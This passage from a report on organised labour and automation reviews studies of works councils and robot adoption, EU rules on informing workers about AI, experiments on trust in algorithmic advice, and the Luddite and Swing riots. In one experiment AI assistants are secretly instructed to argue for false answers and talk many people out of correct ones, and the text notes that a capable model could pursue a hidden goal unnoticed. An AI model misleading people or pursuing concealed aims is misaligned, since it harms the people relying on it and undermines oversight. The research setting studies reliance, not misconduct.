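The differences between plants with and without councils are clearly distinguishable from zero only for training and hiring around adoption, and for productivity afterwards. Plants with councils apparently filled the new jobs by retraining existing staff, while other plants hired more people. Total employment did not differ. Oliver Schlenker, a co-author of the study, attributes the extra productivity to suitable robots and better training, according to *Technologisation*, a summary from ZEW, the Mannheim research institute that published the study.

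Plants with and without councils had about the same number of robots per worker, but different kinds. The share of robots inside safety fences was 17 percentage points higher at plants with councils. Fenced robots tend to be large, fast and productive, and could injure anyone within reach. Findeisen and colleagues treat the fence as a sign of quality. The cheaper alternative is often a collaborative robot, which manufacturers design to work safely beside people. The study didn't measure injuries or product defects, so it can't show which plants were safer.

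Findeisen and colleagues conclude that councils do not hinder robot adoption, but the evidence for this is weaker than for the effect on retention. Of nearly 12,000 plants, 1.6% adopted their first robots during the period, and plants with a council were 0.4 percentage points less likely to do so. The margin of error runs from about 1.2 points less likely to 0.4 points more likely, so the data are consistent with councils having no effect or preventing a large part of first-time adoption. For having robots at any time, the estimate is very close to zero, with a margin of error of about a third of the average in each direction.

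This uncertainty affects the so-so automation argument too. If councils screen out robots that would save little, plants with councils should skip some purchases that other plants make, unless they buy better machines instead. The faster productivity growth fits this screening explanation, but it also fits a simpler one, that well-run firms are more likely to have a council and to get more out of new equipment. The researchers say that the comparisons between plants don't identify cause and effect. A direct test would need a record of the robots that firms considered and rejected.

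The estimates for individual workers are more reliable because each worker has a twin and several years of earlier history. They held up, though with less precision, when the researchers allowed for plant size and other investments made at the same time. But councils were not assigned to plants at random, and plants whose staff organised one may differ in ways the survey missed.

The results are also about robots, whose mistakes are usually easier to see than those of a sepsis alert.

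### Other studies in Europe

Genz and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion about digital technology in general, which for them included robotics, online platforms and data analysis. They used the 2016 round of the same German survey, in which managers rated how well equipped their workplace was compared with others in their industry. When they reweighted the sample so that workplaces with and without councils matched on size and other characteristics, those with councils were less well equipped. Before reweighting, about 27% of workplaces without a council had not considered digital technology at all, against 11% of those with one, but large workplaces are more likely to have both a council and modern equipment.

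In workplaces where many employees did physically demanding jobs, however, councils were associated with more digital equipment. Councils may therefore be selective, favouring systems that spare their own members heavy lifting or dangerous surroundings. This makes workers safer, but it wouldn't help a council judge whether a system is safe for customers.

This study measures managers' opinions of their equipment, and managers who negotiate with a council may judge by a different standard. Belloc and colleagues instead used a 2019 survey that asked more than 20,000 workplaces across the EU whether they had particular technologies. About a quarter had a union, works council or similar body. After adjustment for size, industry, country and other differences, these workplaces were 1.4 percentage points more likely to use robots and 3.8 points more likely to use software that analyses data to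 improve production or services. Across all workplaces, 7% used robots and 45% used such software.

The link was not strongest where there had been strikes, as it should have been if these firms had automated to escape their unions. It largely disappeared when the researchers accounted for how much influence representatives had over training, working time and the organisation of work. This suggests that such influence, or something that accompanies it, explains the higher adoption.

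A survey taken at one time can't rule out that modern firms attract unions, so Belloc and colleagues also studied Italy, where workers gain the right to set up a representative body when their firm has more than 15 employees. Firms just above and just below that line should otherwise be alike. Representation raised the share of firms that bought advanced digital tools by about 6 percentage points and had no detectable effect on robot adoption. Firms above the line also did more training, but their rates of hiring and departure were no different. The results depend on details of the method. Italian law also changes other rules at 15 employees, including protection against dismissal. The researchers tried to allow for this, but it still makes the comparison less reliable.

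Presidente's comparison of 35 mostly rich countries and 18 industries from 1993 to 2015 supports the view that strong labour protections speed up the adoption of robots in particular. In industries whose equipment is hard to resell, such as carmaking, countries with labour-friendly institutions installed roughly 0.2 to 0.4 more robots per thousand workers. They also invested less in other equipment, as the hold-up model predicts. An earlier version, Presidente (2019), found that labour institutions predicted 30% of the variation between countries in robots per worker, about three times as much as population age.

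The relationship is fairly weak when examined in detail. Of the four measures of labour-friendliness in the later version, only the strength of employee representation was statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The share of workers in unions showed no relationship. Japan's car industry had about 100 robots per thousand workers in 2013, as many as France's, although union agreements cover fewer than a fifth of workers in Japan. Presidente cautions that industry-level data can't establish cause and effect.

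### Why American unions may be different

In the United States, studies by the economist Barry Hirsch and others found that unionised firms invested less than comparable non-union firms. A 2003 review by Naercio Menezes-Filho and John Van Reenen found that North American studies consistently linked unions to lower spending on research and development, while European studies generally did not.

The level at which wages are negotiated may explain the contrast. An American union usually bargains with one employer, so it can claim part of that employer's gains from a new machine. In much of Europe, unions negotiate wages for an entire industry, which leaves the representatives inside a firm to deal with training, schedules and how staff use the equipment. Belloc and colleagues found a stronger link between representation and technology in countries with more centralised wage bargaining, which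 fits this explanation.

If it is right, the German results can't simply be applied to an American hospital or port. American unions may slow investment more than works councils do, although these studies cover research spending and equipment in general, and some of the missing investment may have gone to the firm's other sites. The studies also predate modern AI and offer little help in judging whether a nurses' union with a notice clause delays an alert system by a month or a year.

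### AI in firms with works councils

*The Growing Use of AI in the Workplace* (Krzywdzinski and Wotschack, 2026) reports Weizenbaum Institute surveys of 385 German firms in 2024 and 440 in 2025. Works councils have not kept AI out of these firms. The share regularly using at least one AI application rose from 50% to 62%, and another 12% were running pilots in 2025.

But every firm in the surveys had a works council, so they can't show whether AI would have spread faster without one. The researchers chose industries with high potential for AI and left out firms with fewer than 50 employees. The 160 firms that took part in both years give a better idea of the trend, and their AI use rose more slowly in several areas, such as IT departments, where it went from 45% to 49%.

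Agreements between management and councils on AI are becoming more common. Four firms had a specialised agreement in 2024, and 31 had one in 2025. Among the firms surveyed twice, the number rose from 2 to 12, so the increase isn't just due to a change in the sample. Still, the 31 firms are only about one in eight of the 233 where researchers interviewed a council member in 2025. The survey did not examine whether the agreements require testing or human review, or mainly restrict surveillance.

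Krzywdzinski and Wotschack report that in about half of firms, management regularly involved the council in introducing new technology. In the other half, councils had to fight even for rights that the law guarantees, and the disputes concerned how long pilots should last, whether to bring in outside experts, and how to handle data and performance monitoring. In 2025, 53% of councils took part when the firm introduced new technology, but only 35% took part in the planning stage, when changing the design would be easiest.

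Councils are also learning more about AI, though from a low base. The share who said management had told them enough to understand the AI in use rose from 25% to 37%. Since 2021 German councils have been able to bring in an outside AI expert at the company's expense, but only 17% had done so by 2025. Because this right applies only to AI, it has created a new dispute over what counts as AI. Council members reported such disagreements with management in 28% of firms, up from 22% a year earlier.

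Forty firms reported in 2025 that they had dropped an AI application in IT after a pilot, 21 reported the same in human resources and 15 in procurement. Krzywdzinski and Wotschack attribute the withdrawals to inflated expectations and do not report whether any council had objected. The withdrawals are evidence that firms can reverse AI adoption, which strengthens the case for trials over outright refusal.

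How firms used their productivity gains from AI may also matter for safety. Among managers who saw such gains, 82% said their firm had used the time saved to improve products and eliminate errors, while 40% reported staff reductions. These are managers' own accounts, and the data include no firms without councils for comparison, so they can't show whether councils influenced the choice.

The Oxford Internet Institute's *Worker Voice and AI Adoption* project may fill that gap. It combines company records with new surveys of employers to study how German works councils affect which AI tools firms adopt and how they use them. The project began in November 2025, runs until September 2028, and has not yet reported results.

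### What European employers must tell workers about AI

Few countries give workers as much say as Germany does, but EU law gives workers in every member state some right to information. A 2002 directive requires larger employers to inform and consult workers' representatives about decisions likely to substantially change how people work. Under the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, employers must also tell workers' representatives and the workers who will be subject to a high-risk AI system before using it at work. High-risk systems include software that screens job applicants, evaluates performance or helps to decide promotions and dismissals. The duty to tell workers was due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the rules for these systems until as late as December 2027.

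Another directive covers people who work through digital platforms, such as food couriers. Platforms must tell them about automated systems that monitor them or make decisions about them, and must have a person review important decisions on request. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law.

These duties give workers information but no veto, and they mainly concern software used on the workers themselves. A sepsis alert sorts patients, so the AI Act probably wouldn't require a hospital to tell its nurses before introducing one. In a German hospital run by a company, the works council would have a say if the alert recorded how quickly each nurse responded.

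## Do people distrust AI most where it is least reliable?

Workers' distrust of AI protects other people only if workers reject bad systems and bad advice more often than good ones. Experiments suggest that people do this rather poorly on their own. They do it much better when they soon learn whether each piece of advice was right, but many workplaces don't give them that feedback.

### Rejecting the better forecaster

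Psychologists have known since the 1950s that statistical formulas usually predict outcomes such as students' grades better than human experts do. A 2000 review of 136 studies found the formulas about 10% more accurate on average. People often prefer the human anyway, and Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey tried to find out why in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015).

In the first of their five studies, 361 people in a university laboratory acted as business school admissions officers. They read a few facts about a real former applicant, such as test scores and work experience, and predicted that student's percentile rank among classmates. A statistical model made predictions from the same facts.

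The researchers randomly divided participants into four groups. One group practised on 15 applicants and saw the right answer after each. Another watched the model predict 15 applicants and saw the right answers. A third did both at once, so they could compare themselves with the model, and the last group had no practice. Everyone then faced ten new applicants. Before starting, they chose whether their own predictions or the model's would decide their pay for all ten, at a dollar for each prediction within five percentiles of the truth.

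The model would have earned people $1.78 on average, against $1.38 for their own predictions. But people who had watched the model make predictions were much less likely to choose it than people who hadn't, even if they had seen it beat them. Across the five studies, the model did better in front of 83% of those who saw both sets of predictions. Two of the studies used a different task, ranking American states by airline passengers. People's errors there were almost twice as large as the model's, and those who had watched the model were still less likely to choose it.

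People seem to forgive a human's mistakes more easily than a model's. Watching the model make mistakes lowered confidence in it in all four studies that compared groups, while watching a human make larger mistakes lowered confidence in the human in only one. These participants saw the right answer every time, and this feedback made their choices worse.

Participants were also more willing to bet on the model over a stranger's predictions than over their own. Dietvorst and colleagues suggest that people may be more averse to an algorithm that threatens to replace them, though they warn that this rests on a comparison between separate experiments. If they are right, the workers most likely to organise against a system are also the most likely to underrate it.

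Other experiments found the opposite preference. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm Appreciation*, found that lay people relied more on advice from an algorithm than on advice from a person. This preference weakened when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. Professionals who made forecasts regularly relied on the algorithm less than lay people did, which made them less accurate. This is a problem for the safety argument, because workers' expertise is the main reason to expect them to spot a bad system, and here the experts discounted good advice.

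People are much more willing to use an algorithm when they have a little control over its predictions. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) asked 288 people to predict how high school students had done on a mathematics test, with help from a model that was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Only 32% chose to use the model when they had to accept its predictions unchanged, compared with 76% when they could adjust each prediction by up to 10 percentiles and 73% when they could overrule half of the predictions. People with the 10-percentile allowance changed the predictions by fewer than 5 percentiles on average. They also predicted more accurately than people who had to accept the model's predictions unchanged or not use it, mostly because more of them used the model.

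A right to override might therefore lead workers to use AI more, which employers who resist such clauses may not expect. That would make people safer if the system is good. But this experiment had only a model that was better than the people using it, with no bad model for comparison, so the result gives no reason to think that a little control would make people more willing to use good systems than bad ones.

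### What two large reviews found

Researchers have since run hundreds of similar experiments. To combine the results, they convert each one to d, the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of scores within a group). A negative d here means that people responded less well to AI than to the human alternative.

*Not all AI is created equal* (2025) combined 440 results from two decades of consumer experiments with 76,142 people. It found a small average aversion to AI (d = −0.21). If ratings follow a bell curve, about 58% of people who judged a human would give a higher rating than the average person who judged AI. The aversion was smaller in more realistic studies, and it has shrunk over time to near zero in the most recent years, particularly for judgements of competence. People responded most negatively to robots, and more negatively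 in transport and public safety than in business and management.

The other review, *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), covers 442 results from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. It found that people preferred AI (d = 0.27) when they thought it more capable than a human and saw no need to treat each case individually. Otherwise they preferred the human (d = −0.50). Nursing and therapy probably belong in the second group, since most people want treatment that suits them personally. The preference for AI was also stronger in countries with low unemployment. Perhaps people like AI better when they are less likely to lose a job to it, though these countries differ from others in many other ways.

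These averages show that people pay some attention to what AI can do rather than simply disliking it. But they respond to how capable they think it is, and a negative d indicates aversion whether or not that aversion is justified. The decline over time could mean that people have noticed AI improving or have simply got used to it. To find out whether distrust follows reliability, researchers have to change how reliable the AI is and see whether people notice.

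### Changing how often the AI is wrong

Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, did this with an AI tool that draws diagrams. They showed 577 American adults ten of the tool's attempts, of which one, three or five had failed. Participants then bid for the chance to use it themselves, with a 50-cent reward if it drew the right diagram.

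| Failures seen in ten attempts | Average bid | Average winnings at that failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 cents | 45 cents |
| 3 | 24 cents | 35 cents |
| 5 | 21 cents | 25 cents |

The right-hand column is the reward multiplied by the tool's success rate. Bids fell as failures rose, so distrust did follow reliability, but they fell by only 6 cents while the tool's value fell by 20. People undervalued the best version by far the most. Some undervaluing is reasonable, since participants had to write their own instructions and may dislike gambling. But such caution would lower all the bids, and it does less to explain why they were so close together. Failures on easy diagrams did not put people off significantly more than failures on hard ones.

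*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested much larger differences in reliability. Participants answered 30 questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with an AI assistant, for up to five minutes each, and gave a new answer. The researchers had secretly told the assistant which answer to argue for. In the first four conversations it argued for the right answer every time (helpful), half the time (mixed) or never (unhelpful). In the fifth it always disagreed with the participant.

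Some participants learned the right answer after each conversation and others never did. The table gives the share who adopted the assistant's answer in the fifth conversation.

| Fifth question | Right answers shown? | Helpful | Mixed | Unhelpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One the participant was unsure about | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| One the participant was unsure about | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
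| One the participant had right and felt sure about | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| One the participant had right and felt sure about | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |

Without feedback, the assistant's record made no detectable difference. An assistant that had been wrong all four times still talked 48% of people out of a correct answer they felt sure about. The difference from the 38% in the comparison condition could be due to chance. With feedback, people were about three times as likely to follow the helpful assistant as the unhelpful one.

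But in the last two rows of the table the assistant's fifth answer was always wrong, so the 67% are people who made a mistake because feedback had taught them to trust the assistant with a good record. Feedback may therefore help a workforce decide which system to keep out while making individuals worse at catching errors in the system they keep.

Feedback made people much better at choosing between systems. With feedback, they rejected the unhelpful assistant's answer 79% of the time and the helpful one's 33% of the time, a ratio of about 2.4. Without it, the figures were 52% and 62%, a ratio of about 0.8. In the earlier invented example of 100 proposed systems, resistance did more good than harm if workers were at least 1.33 times as likely to block a harmful system as a useful one. If workers blocked systems at the rates in this experiment, they would meet that threshold only with feedback.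 However, rejecting one answer is much easier than getting a system withdrawn.

People did have some sense of when the assistant was wrong. In the two experiments that used unsure fifth questions, an assistant with no record yet persuaded 84% of those who disagreed with it when it argued for the truth and 57% when it argued for a falsehood. Participants who got no feedback also rated the helpful assistant as wrong less often than the others, but they didn't act on this in the fifth conversation.

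Jones and colleagues also compared AI with human advisers given the same instructions. The AI was more persuasive overall (83% against 65%). Human advisers succeeded 65% of the time when their final answer was true and 33% when it was false, while the AI succeeded 78% and 63% of the time. The AI's smaller gap suggests that its false arguments were harder to see through, although the difference in gaps could be due to chance. The AI's messages were about four times as long as the humans'.

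The assistants in these experiments tried to persuade people, unlike a hospital's alert system, and most participants were students answering puzzle questions. Nurses know far more about patients than these students knew about physics. But even participants who knew the assistant was often wrong rated it about equally likely to be making mistakes or misleading them on purpose. This matters for the most powerful models too, because workers could notice a model's bad answers without noticing that it was pursuing some other goal.

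### Cadets and the public

People who have trained for a job might judge AI advice better than students answering puzzles. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) tested this by comparing 236 cadets at West Point, the United States Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public in nine countries who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

Each person had 7 or 10 seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then usually received advice, which the researchers attributed to either an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right. Both kinds of mistake can kill people in this setting. Kahn and colleagues cite the American warship whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after rejecting the combat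 system's correct identification of it as civilian.

| Share of the easier rounds with AI advice | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Rejected right advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The shares above are of all the rounds in the comparison, including those with right advice. In rounds where the AI was wrong, the cadets had an estimated 8.3% chance of following it, compared with 18.2% for the public, after adjustment for things like age, skill at the task and knowledge of AI. The cadets were no better at accepting right advice, so whatever protected them from over-reliance didn't reduce under-reliance.

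The figures for rejected advice are probably too high. Kahn and colleagues describe them as covering cases where the AI contradicted the person's first answer, but they are based on 516 rounds for the cadets and 1,592 for the public, about the total number of easier rounds with AI advice. If the count includes rounds where the AI agreed, people who correctly stuck to their first answer would appear to have rejected good advice.

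The cadets also changed their answers more often when told that an adviser had gone through extensive testing (8.5% of rounds) than when told it was still in testing (4.6%). For the public the two rates were almost identical. Distrust like the cadets' would make a notice clause useful, provided the notice included test results.

It isn't clear that West Point's training caused any of this. The cadets were already better at the task, getting 77% right in practice against 52% for the public. They also took the survey in 2025, while the public took it in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. Kahn and colleagues argue that the gap in time matters little, but acknowledge that they can't prove the effect of training.

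### When somebody is watching

At work, people also have to think about how their use of AI looks to others. For *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2025) hired 450 American freelancers through Upwork, an online marketplace for remote work, to sort blurred pictures into 16 categories such as cat, chair and truck. The workers gave an answer, saw an AI's suggestion and could then switch to it. Almog told them, truthfully, that the AI was right 85% of the time. A human resources specialist would then rate the workers, and the ratings would help decide who got more work at double the pay.

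The specialist saw every worker's final accuracy, and for some workers also saw how often they had switched to the AI's answer. Workers whose switching was visible switched in 26.2% of cases, compared with 30.5% for the others, and their accuracy was lower, at 76.4% compared with 79.1%. They were less willing to be seen trusting the AI, but no more selective about when to trust it. Both groups did worse than the 85% they could have expected from accepting every suggestion.

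Workers knew that the specialist was supposed to judge them only on how accurate they would be at the same task, with the same AI. It made no difference when Almog also told them that the specialist knew about their strong record on the platform. Workers whose AI use might appear in their public feedback were more than twice as likely as the others to choose confidence in their own judgement as the quality they wanted it to mention. Their fear had some basis. When Almog rehired some of these workers and had them rate each other, they marked people down slightly more for accepting three extra AI suggestions than for one wrong answer, although they stood to earn more by being matched with an accurate partner.

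Almog's model shows why this costs accuracy. Write κ for the chance that the AI is right and λ for the penalty a worker expects for each visible switch, measured in points of accuracy. The worker does best by accepting the AI's suggestion whenever their confidence in their own answer is below

κ − λ

With no penalty and an AI that is right 85% of the time, the worker should switch to the AI's answer whenever they are less than 85% sure of their own. If they expect a penalty worth 10 points, they switch only when they are less than 75% sure. Between 75% and 85%, they keep an answer that is more likely to be wrong than the AI's. If managers instead reward agreement with the AI, the penalty λ is negative, and workers give up answers that are more likely to be right than the AI's. Almog's experiment tested only whether visibility changed behaviour, and it found the penalty. A hospital that questions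 nurses about every override would create the opposite problem, with nurses deferring to the AI too often.

Contract clauses that limit monitoring may therefore improve safety more than they seem to. If managers can't use records of AI use or overrides in appraisals, workers have less reason to feign confidence or obedience. But the same records are the best way to find out whether the overrides were right. A clause could let the employer and the union study them with workers' names removed.

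### Paying less attention to better systems

The worst errors may come from systems that are usually right. A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made significantly more over-reliance errors with automation that was consistently very accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua also found that recruiters working with AI paid less attention as the AI improved.

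Better AI can still do less harm overall, even if its users check it less carefully. Suppose a system is wrong in 10% of cases and its users catch half of the errors, so 5% get through. If a better version is wrong in 4% of cases and its more relaxed users catch only a tenth of the errors, 3.6% get through and people are safer. If the better version is wrong in 6% of cases and users still catch only a tenth of the errors, 5.4% get through and people are worse off. A small improvement can therefore do harm by making users less careful, while a large one usually won't.

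This weakens contract clauses that require a human to review every output. These clauses are most useful when the system is bad enough to keep reviewers alert. As it improves, the clauses still protect reviewers' jobs, but reviewers catch a smaller share of the errors. An employer could counteract this by inserting outputs with known errors and telling reviewers afterwards how many they caught, which is the feedback that made a difference in Jones and colleagues' experiments.

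### Were the professionals right to override?

Most of this evidence comes from people who don't do the job in question. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured both over-reliance and under-reliance, or something equivalent, and 20 of them used novices. Unions argue that workers' judgement deserves protection because workers are not novices.

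Studies of professionals give mixed support to the idea that people distrust AI most where it is least reliable. *Human Trust in AI* (Irlenbusch, 2026), a survey of experiments in economics, describes several that compared decisions with and without human intervention. In Wang and colleagues' 2026 study of lending, people improved on the algorithm when they managed to correct its bad recommendations, especially when they had plenty of information and could question the advice. In Kim and colleagues' 2024 study, managers overrode an algorithm partly to suit their existing beliefs or their own interests, and lost some of the gains from its predictions. In Awuah and colleagues' 2026 study of teacher screening in Ghana, evaluators with AI help ignored its recommendations and went back to grading in their own ways, and the AI did better alone.

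Whether an override is good seems to depend on whether the person has information the software lacks. The emergency nurse, for example, noticed a dialysis catheter before giving fluids, whereas the evaluators in Ghana apparently had little to add. A right to override is therefore most useful to workers who can see the patient, the machine or the street, and least useful to those who look at the same file as the software. Union contracts could give the broadest override rights to staff who have information of their own.

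Professionals may also reject good advice because they expect to be blamed if it turns out badly. Irlenbusch cites a 2022 study by Allen and Choudhury in which experienced workers were more averse to an algorithm because they felt more accountable for accepting its mistakes. Rejecting advice for this reason is a sensible response to an unfair rule, and the contracts that protect employees from blame for a system's errors remove that reason. But those contracts may create another problem, since other experiments in the survey found that people delegate to machines partly to escape blame. A rule that protected employees who accept reasonable advice, but held them responsible for ignoring obvious errors, would deal with both problems, though it would be hard to write.

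### Could unions supply the feedback?

The experiments suggest that feedback is the best way to turn general distrust into accurate distrust, but their results are mixed on how well it works. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, people learned which assistant to trust only when they got feedback. In the 2015 forecasting experiments, people who saw the right answer every time became less willing to use the better forecaster.

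The kind of feedback probably matters. Jones and colleagues compared assistants that were always right with assistants that were always wrong, so four questions were enough to tell them apart. In the task about business students, the model was off by about 23 percentiles on average and people by about 27, so both looked bad. Participants saw each of the model's mistakes but had to work out that their own were larger on average. Feedback can't be the whole explanation, because people also turned away from the airline model, which was about twice as accurate as they were.

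Other studies in Irlenbusch's survey suggest that feedback helps when it covers people's own performance as well as the algorithm's. Managers in one hiring experiment overestimated how good they were at recruiting, and handed more decisions to a better algorithm after they saw their own errors. In forecasting tasks, people became less averse to the algorithm as they learned how its results compared with theirs. But feedback rarely removed their wish to stay in control. Explanations of how an algorithm worked helped less. They did not increase acceptance in the hiring experiment, and in another experiment they lowered trust because people found the algorithm's reasoning odd. Raees and Papangelis found that attempts to help people rely on AI more appropriately had a positive effect in seven of the studies they reviewed, a negative effect in five and no clear effect in six.

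Most workers get little feedback of either kind. A nurse may never hear what happened to a patient who moved to another ward, and a caseworker may not learn that a rejected claim was valid. Each worker also sees too few cases to judge a system. Suppose one tool is wrong 5% of the time and another 10%, and each worker checks 20 outputs. About a quarter of the workers using the better tool would see two or more errors, while about an eighth of those using the worse tool would see none. Many of them would reach the wrong conclusion from accurate observations. If 100 workers using each tool combined their results, the difference would be obvious, with about 100 errors in 2,000 outputs from the better tool and 200 in 2,000 from the worse one.

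A union is well placed to do this because it has members in many departments, often at several employers that use the same software, and can protect people who report faults. Reports through a union could also influence members who have seen no errors themselves. In *Interaction Context is Key*, Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe (2025) combined 89 results from 32 experiments on reducing algorithm aversion. One of the approaches they consider most promising is telling people how many others found the algorithm useful. Telling workers how many colleagues caught it making mistakes should increase aversion. The experiments measured whether aversion fell, which is an improvement only if the algorithm is good.

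None of these experiments involved a union or tested whether workers who pool error reports come to distrust the right systems. The evidence gives some reason to doubt that a simple list of complaints would have this effect. People report errors but seldom report ordinary successes, so a union would know that a tool had made 100 mistakes but not whether it had made them in 1,000 outputs or 100,000. Members who already dislike the tool would report more errors. The list would also omit mistakes that people made before the tool arrived, so members would see only the machine's errors, much like the participants who watched only the model in 2015. Circulating such a list could make members more distrustful of a good system.

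To solve this problem, a union would need the total number of outputs, which the employer usually has, and an error rate for the same work done without AI. It would also need someone to check the reports, for example against the patient's diagnosis, because a nurse can be wrong in believing that an alert was false.

The speed of feedback also matters. Participants in Jones and colleagues' experiments learned the right answer immediately after each conversation, and the researchers doubt that people learn as well from delayed feedback. A committee that meets twice a year, like the one at the New York Times, can give feedback only slowly.

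## What did refusing earlier machines achieve?

Workers refused machines long before AI existed, and the outcomes are known. Four groups did so on a large scale: the English textile workers called Luddites, the farm labourers who attacked threshing machines in 1830, New York's newspaper typographers, and dockworkers. These cases show what refusal can win and how long the gains last. They show little about how well workers can spot a faulty system, because most of the machines did what their owners wanted.

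### The Luddites

The Luddites destroyed textile machinery in the English Midlands and north between 1811 and 1816. The first of them had specific complaints, as Griffin explains in *Luddism, Machine-Breaking and the Swing Riots*. In February and March 1811, knitters near Nottingham broke into workshops, took the jack-wires out of the stocking frames (knitting machines) and left them in local churches as hostages. They wanted the hosiers, the merchants who controlled the trade, to pay fair prices in cash instead of goods and to employ only men who had served an apprenticeship. They also wanted the hosiers to stop using larger frames to make "cut-ups", cheap stockings cut and sewn from a broad piece of fabric instead of knitted to shape. When the hosiers refused, the knitters destroyed about 60 frames in one night.

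The attackers could be selective. That November, a man was shot dead as his group forced its way into a hosier's house at Bulwell. The others smashed the wide frames and the furniture but left the standard frames alone. Later groups also broke some standard frames whose owners paid low rates or employed women on them.

The Luddites' complaint about cut-ups, stockings sewn from pieces cut out of wide knitted cloth, is the closest they came to the modern argument that a machine does bad work. But wide frames also let hosiers replace men with women at lower pay, so the knitters would probably have objected even if the stockings had been good. A badly made stocking doesn't injure anyone, and some customers may have welcomed a cheap one.

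In Yorkshire, shearing frames threatened the whole craft of the croppers, who trimmed the raised surface of woollen cloth by hand. The frames did the same job with less labour. Raids around Leeds in the spring of 1812 were so intense that within a fortnight raiders had broken, or owners had disabled, most shearing frames outside the largest mills. The large mills were harder to attack. Soldiers helped to drive off an assault on one of them in April, and croppers then murdered another mill owner.

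According to Hobsbawm's *The machine breakers* (1952), the government sent 12,000 troops against the Luddites, more than Wellington took to the Iberian Peninsula in 1808. Parliament raised the maximum penalty for frame-breaking to death, from 14 years' transportation to a penal colony.

The Luddites won some temporary pay rises, but their raids did not stop the factories. Smaller campaigns elsewhere delayed machines for longer. Griffin reports that protests in Somerset in 1776 and 1781 kept spinning jennies out of general use there until the late 1780s. In Wiltshire, cloth finishers burned mills and farm buildings in 1802, and for several years afterwards only the most determined employers used the new finishing machines. Petitioners in 1816, quoted by Hobsbawm, recalled that during the war there had been "no giggs nor Frames at Trowbridge" but complained that their number was now growing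 daily. If the petitioners remembered correctly, Trowbridge may have gone without the machines for over a decade.

Delay could also hurt the workers who won it. Hobsbawm mentions a belief that employers kept machines out of Norwich because they feared its weavers. Griffin writes that by 1816 competition from Yorkshire, which had more capital and machinery, had put most of the cloth industry of Essex and East Anglia out of work. Norwich is in East Anglia, but nobody has shown that fear of its weavers caused the decline.

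### What historians disagree about

Hobsbawm called machine-breaking "collective bargaining by riot". Knitters worked in scattered cottages, often on frames they rented from the hosier, so they couldn't picket a factory gate, and if they went on strike, hungry neighbours might take the work. Breaking the frames guaranteed that the work stopped. Hobsbawm's view that the Midland knitters had no quarrel with new machinery at all seems too strong, because the men at Bulwell destroyed one type of frame and spared another.

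E. P. Thompson's *The Making of the English Working Class* (1963) presents Luddism as political resistance to the loss of laws that had protected working people and to the imposition of free-market economics. The timing fits this interpretation, since Parliament repealed limits on hiring unapprenticed workers in the woollen trades in 1809, and mass petitions failed to win the government's support.

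Economic historians have been more interested in whether the Luddites were right about the economy. Mokyr's *The Political Economy of Technological Change* (1997) points out that nineteenth-century Britain did not suffer the lasting rise in unemployment that the Luddites feared. Carl Benedikt Frey's *The Technology Trap* (2019) argues that the Luddites judged their own prospects correctly, because wages stagnated for decades while output grew. These claims are compatible. Mokyr also notes that older craftsmen mostly stayed out of the factories, which relied on children and teenagers, and that it was no consolation to them if their children did better.

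Frey and Hobsbawm agree that the new industrialists prevailed because the state took their side. Many small employers also disliked the machines, and in Nottinghamshire, according to Hobsbawm, nobody informed on a Luddite.

### The Swing riots

Farm labourers threshed grain by hand in winter, beating it with a hinged stick called a flail to separate it from the husk, and this work provided up to half of their winter income. A horse-powered threshing machine made each worker about five times as productive. On 24 August 1830, a group of labourers, craftsmen and small farmers in East Kent began destroying the machines of farmers who had ignored a warning to stop using them. The protests spread across the country, and some of the threatening letters were signed "Swing".

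Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, tested whether threshing machines caused the unrest. They searched newspaper advertisements and farming surveys for the machines in 9,674 parishes and compared their locations with records of more than 3,000 incidents. Riots broke out in 26.1% of parishes with a recorded machine and 13.6% of those without.

Some other difference between parishes could explain that gap, so Caprettini and Voth also compared parishes by soil type. Early threshing machines were profitable only for wheat, which English farmers tended to grow on lighter soil. Parishes with light soil therefore had more machines for a reason unrelated to how angry their labourers were. They also had more riots in 1830, but not in earlier decades. By this method, each extra recorded machine led to about six more incidents, although the average parish had only 0.3. That figure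 can't be taken literally, partly because the records miss most machines. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but advertisements mentioned a machine in only 36 of them, so each recorded machine probably stands for several.

The link between machines and riots was about a third as strong in parishes near manufacturing towns, where labourers could find other work. It was stronger where landowners had fenced off more of the common land on which poor families had grazed animals. Labourers therefore seem to have objected mainly to losing their only income.

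The riots probably slowed the spread of threshing machines. Hobsbawm thought they were the most effective machine-breaking of all, because the machines "did not return on anything like the old scale", although the labourers soon lost the wage increases they had won. Collins, in *The Diffusion of the Threshing Machine in Britain, 1790-1880*, agrees that many farmers put their machines away, to placate the labourers or because their landlords told them to. Machines spread faster again after 1835, though many farmers at first threshed only their wheat by machine and kept the flail for other crops. Some employers still had the 1830 riots in mind in the 1860s.

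The length of the delay is uncertain because the surviving evidence doesn't show precisely when and where the machines spread. Farmers also had reasons other than fear to be cautious. Where labour was plentiful, they had less to gain from a machine, and the parish had to pay poor relief to unemployed labourers. Collins reports that some parishes paid farmers to keep using the flail. Machines became common again as farms needed more workers and, from 1850, as people left the countryside. By the 1880s they threshed nearly all British corn.

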